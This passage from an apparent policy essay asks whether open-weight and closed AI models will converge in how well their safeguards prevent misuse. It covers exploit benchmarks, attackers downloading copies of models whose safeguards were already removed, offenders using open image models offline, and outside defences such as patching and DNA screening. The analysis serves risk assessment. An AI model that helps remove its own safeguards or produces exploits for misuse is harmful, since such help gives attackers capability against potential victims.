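The capability lag limits the argument further. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that in July 2026 the leading American models averaged 76.2% on ExploitBench, while K3, the best open model tested, scored 32%. People who downloaded K3 could not get the same help with browser exploits that the strongest models could give. Three months later, Moonshot's next model performed about as well as Mythos 5 on simulated network attacks. Closed models' safeguards thus restrict access to each new ability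 for some months, then lose much of their effect as open models catch up and closed developers move on to newer abilities.

If the lag stays at about five months, closed models' safeguards will always cover some capabilities that open models lack, but each only briefly. How much protection this gives depends on how quickly AI improves. When progress is fast, five months can separate a model that fails at an attack from one that succeeds every time. If progress stopped, open models would catch up and downward convergence would be nearly complete. In *Open Questions On Open Weights*, published on Astral Codex Ten, the blogger Scott Alexander expects the closed lead to remain at around six months, as it has for several years, and considers this enough time for well-behaved closed systems to warn people and prepare defences.

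Many people can't run the best open models themselves. According to Tunguz, an investor who tracks the competition between open and closed models, Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, almost four times as many as GLM-5.3. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that many users have neither the skill nor the incentive to remove safeguards, but it raises concerns about highly motivated users.

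But attackers can rent computers and download a copy of the model whose safeguards someone else has already removed, so these obstacles mainly stop people who are unwilling to spend much money or effort. Those people may be most of the would-be attackers but not the most dangerous ones.

Some kinds of misuse don't require special hardware. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* notes that many well-known image generators can run on a phone or laptop. Casper reports that the Internet Watch Foundation, which works to remove child sexual abuse material from the internet, found that offenders prefer open models because they run offline on the user's own device, where hardly anyone can detect or moderate the output. Because almost anyone can already use an open model instead of a closed one for this kind of abuse, the safeguards of closed image generators can do little to reduce the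 total.

Downward convergence is therefore happening, but unevenly. It comes within months for capable attackers in cybersecurity, has largely happened for abusive images, and may take much longer for people who only use a chatbot on their phone. A closed developer that dropped its safeguards because an open substitute existed would give up protection against that last group without any gain in safety.

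### What matters is the added harm

The remaining argument accepts that open models' safeguards may always be easier to remove, but denies that this has to lead to much more harm:

1. The harm that counts is whatever a release adds to what people can already do with existing tools.
2. For some kinds of misuse, a new open model adds little.
3. Defences outside the model can prevent much of the harm it does add.
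4. Therefore, the residual-harm gap can become small even if removal costs remain unequal.

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* provides the basis for this argument, though it does not predict convergence. It sets out six steps for judging a release. An assessor describes the threat and who is behind it, establishes how much of this harm already happens, and identifies existing defences. The assessor then looks for evidence that open models add to the harm, considers how easily society could defend against any added harm, and states the assumptions and uncertainties.

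The February 2024 paper assessed the added risk from open models in two cases. The researchers judged the risk low for finding software vulnerabilities automatically. Attackers already had tools for this, defenders could use the same tools on their own code first, and the researchers knew of no case in which criminals had succeeded at it with an open model. They judged the added risk considerable for sexual images made of real people without their consent. Older software could already produce such images, and one automated service on the messaging app Telegram had made more than 100,000, but open models could be adapted to depict a particular person and were much easier for non-experts to use.

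The low rating for cybersecurity is out of date. It depended on defenders keeping better access to the best tools and on the balance between attack and defence not changing dramatically. Open models now write working exploits and complete some simulated attacks on their own. The six-step method still works, but an assessor who applied it today would reach a different answer. An open release is permanent, while a finding of low marginal risk applies only to the models and defences of its time.

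#### Patching and DNA screening

Defences outside the model work regardless of which model the attacker used. When a software company fixes a flaw and its customers install the fix, an exploit for that flaw stops working, whether it came from a jailbroken Claude, a modified GLM or a person. In biology, companies that make DNA to order can check each order against known dangerous sequences and ask who the customer is. An attacker with instructions from a model would still need the physical material.

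Suppose that such defences prevent a share *d* of incidents, and the same share for open and closed models. The gap then becomes

H × s × (1 − d)

With the dangerous model and strong service from the table, a *d* of 90% would reduce the gap from 90 incidents to 9 without changing removal costs. Tse and colleagues similarly conclude that a model too dangerous to release in a society with weak defences can be acceptable once those defences are strong, so the right decision about releasing weights can change over time.

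Nobody knows how large *d* is. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes society's defences against AI misuse as uneven and largely untested. An attacker can look for a DNA supplier that doesn't screen orders, and patches don't protect organisations that don't install them. Funding is also short. The report mentions commitments in the tens of millions of dollars from industry-linked initiatives, compared with $33.9 billion of private investment in generative AI in 2024.

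Open models can also strengthen defences. According to Tse and colleagues, the overall effect depends on whether defenders adapt faster than open models improve and attackers obtain them. Defenders can do little to adapt to abusive images, because the harm begins when someone makes and shares the image. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* considers it feasible to crack down on the distribution of models built to make such images, but not to stop the spread of general image generators.

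#### How small risks add up

Comparing each open model only with existing tools can miss how small increases in harm add up across releases that can't be undone. Suppose ten open models come out in turn, and each raises the yearly number of harmful incidents by 5% over the previous level. Every developer can truthfully say that its model added little, but together the models have raised the number by about 63% (1.05¹⁰ ≈ 1.63), an increase nobody decided to accept. If the models were closed, their developers could withdraw them once the total became alarming.

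Supporters of the marginal-risk approach have a partial answer, which is that risks accumulate only when each model gives attackers something new. If ten open models have the same abilities, the last nine add very little, and an old model becomes less dangerous as people fix the flaws it can find. But the leading open models have kept gaining dangerous abilities, so the problem remains. An assessor can avoid it by comparing every release with what was available on a fixed date, say January 2025, as well as with the latest competitor. Similarly, Tse and colleagues recommend that developers periodically review whether the cumulative trend has changed what they should release.

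Alexander is less worried about accumulation, because governments tend to react strongly after a first disaster. AI would probably make biological attacks twice as deadly before it made them a thousand times as deadly, so a small attack would come first and lead to a ban on open weights. The best objection, which Alexander raises, is that such attacks are so rare, and AI is improving so fast, that none may happen between those two points. For example, if serious attempts came once every five years on average and the dangerous transition took a year (both figures are invented), the chance of an attempt during that year would be only about 18%. Alexander replies that AI would also make attempts more frequent, and that hacking alone would cause enough alarm.

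A ban would come too late for the models already published, and these may become more dangerous as people keep finding ways to get more capability from existing weights. A ban would also leave no leading open models to compare with closed ones, rather than making open models safer.

### What experts have forecast

Nobody appears to have published a forecast or expert survey on whether the safeguards of open and closed models will converge. There are forecasts and surveys on related questions, such as Alexander's expectation of a steady six-month lead in abilities, but safeguards could diverge even if that lead stayed the same.

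The closest formal study is the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*. It surveyed specialists in biosecurity and laboratory biology, most of them with doctorates, and forecasters with strong tournament records about the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic. The median expert put the risk at 0.3%, and at 1.5% if language models reached certain levels of ability. This fivefold increase suggests that there is a lot of risk for safeguards in biology to reduce. But the two figures compare levels of ability, not open and closed release. Asking the same people to estimate the risk twice, once with a capable model's weights public and once with the model behind a hosted service, would give a direct estimate of the residual-harm gap.

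Specialists surveyed for *Expert Survey* (2025) rated eight areas of research on AI reliability and security as highly important but not tractable with $10 million over two years. These included confidential computing and managing the keys that protect model weights, both of which developers would need in order to release encrypted weights that run only on approved hardware. The ratings are a reason not to expect this compromise between open and closed release soon, but they are not a forecast that it will fail, because the specialists were judging what a fairly small research programme could achieve.
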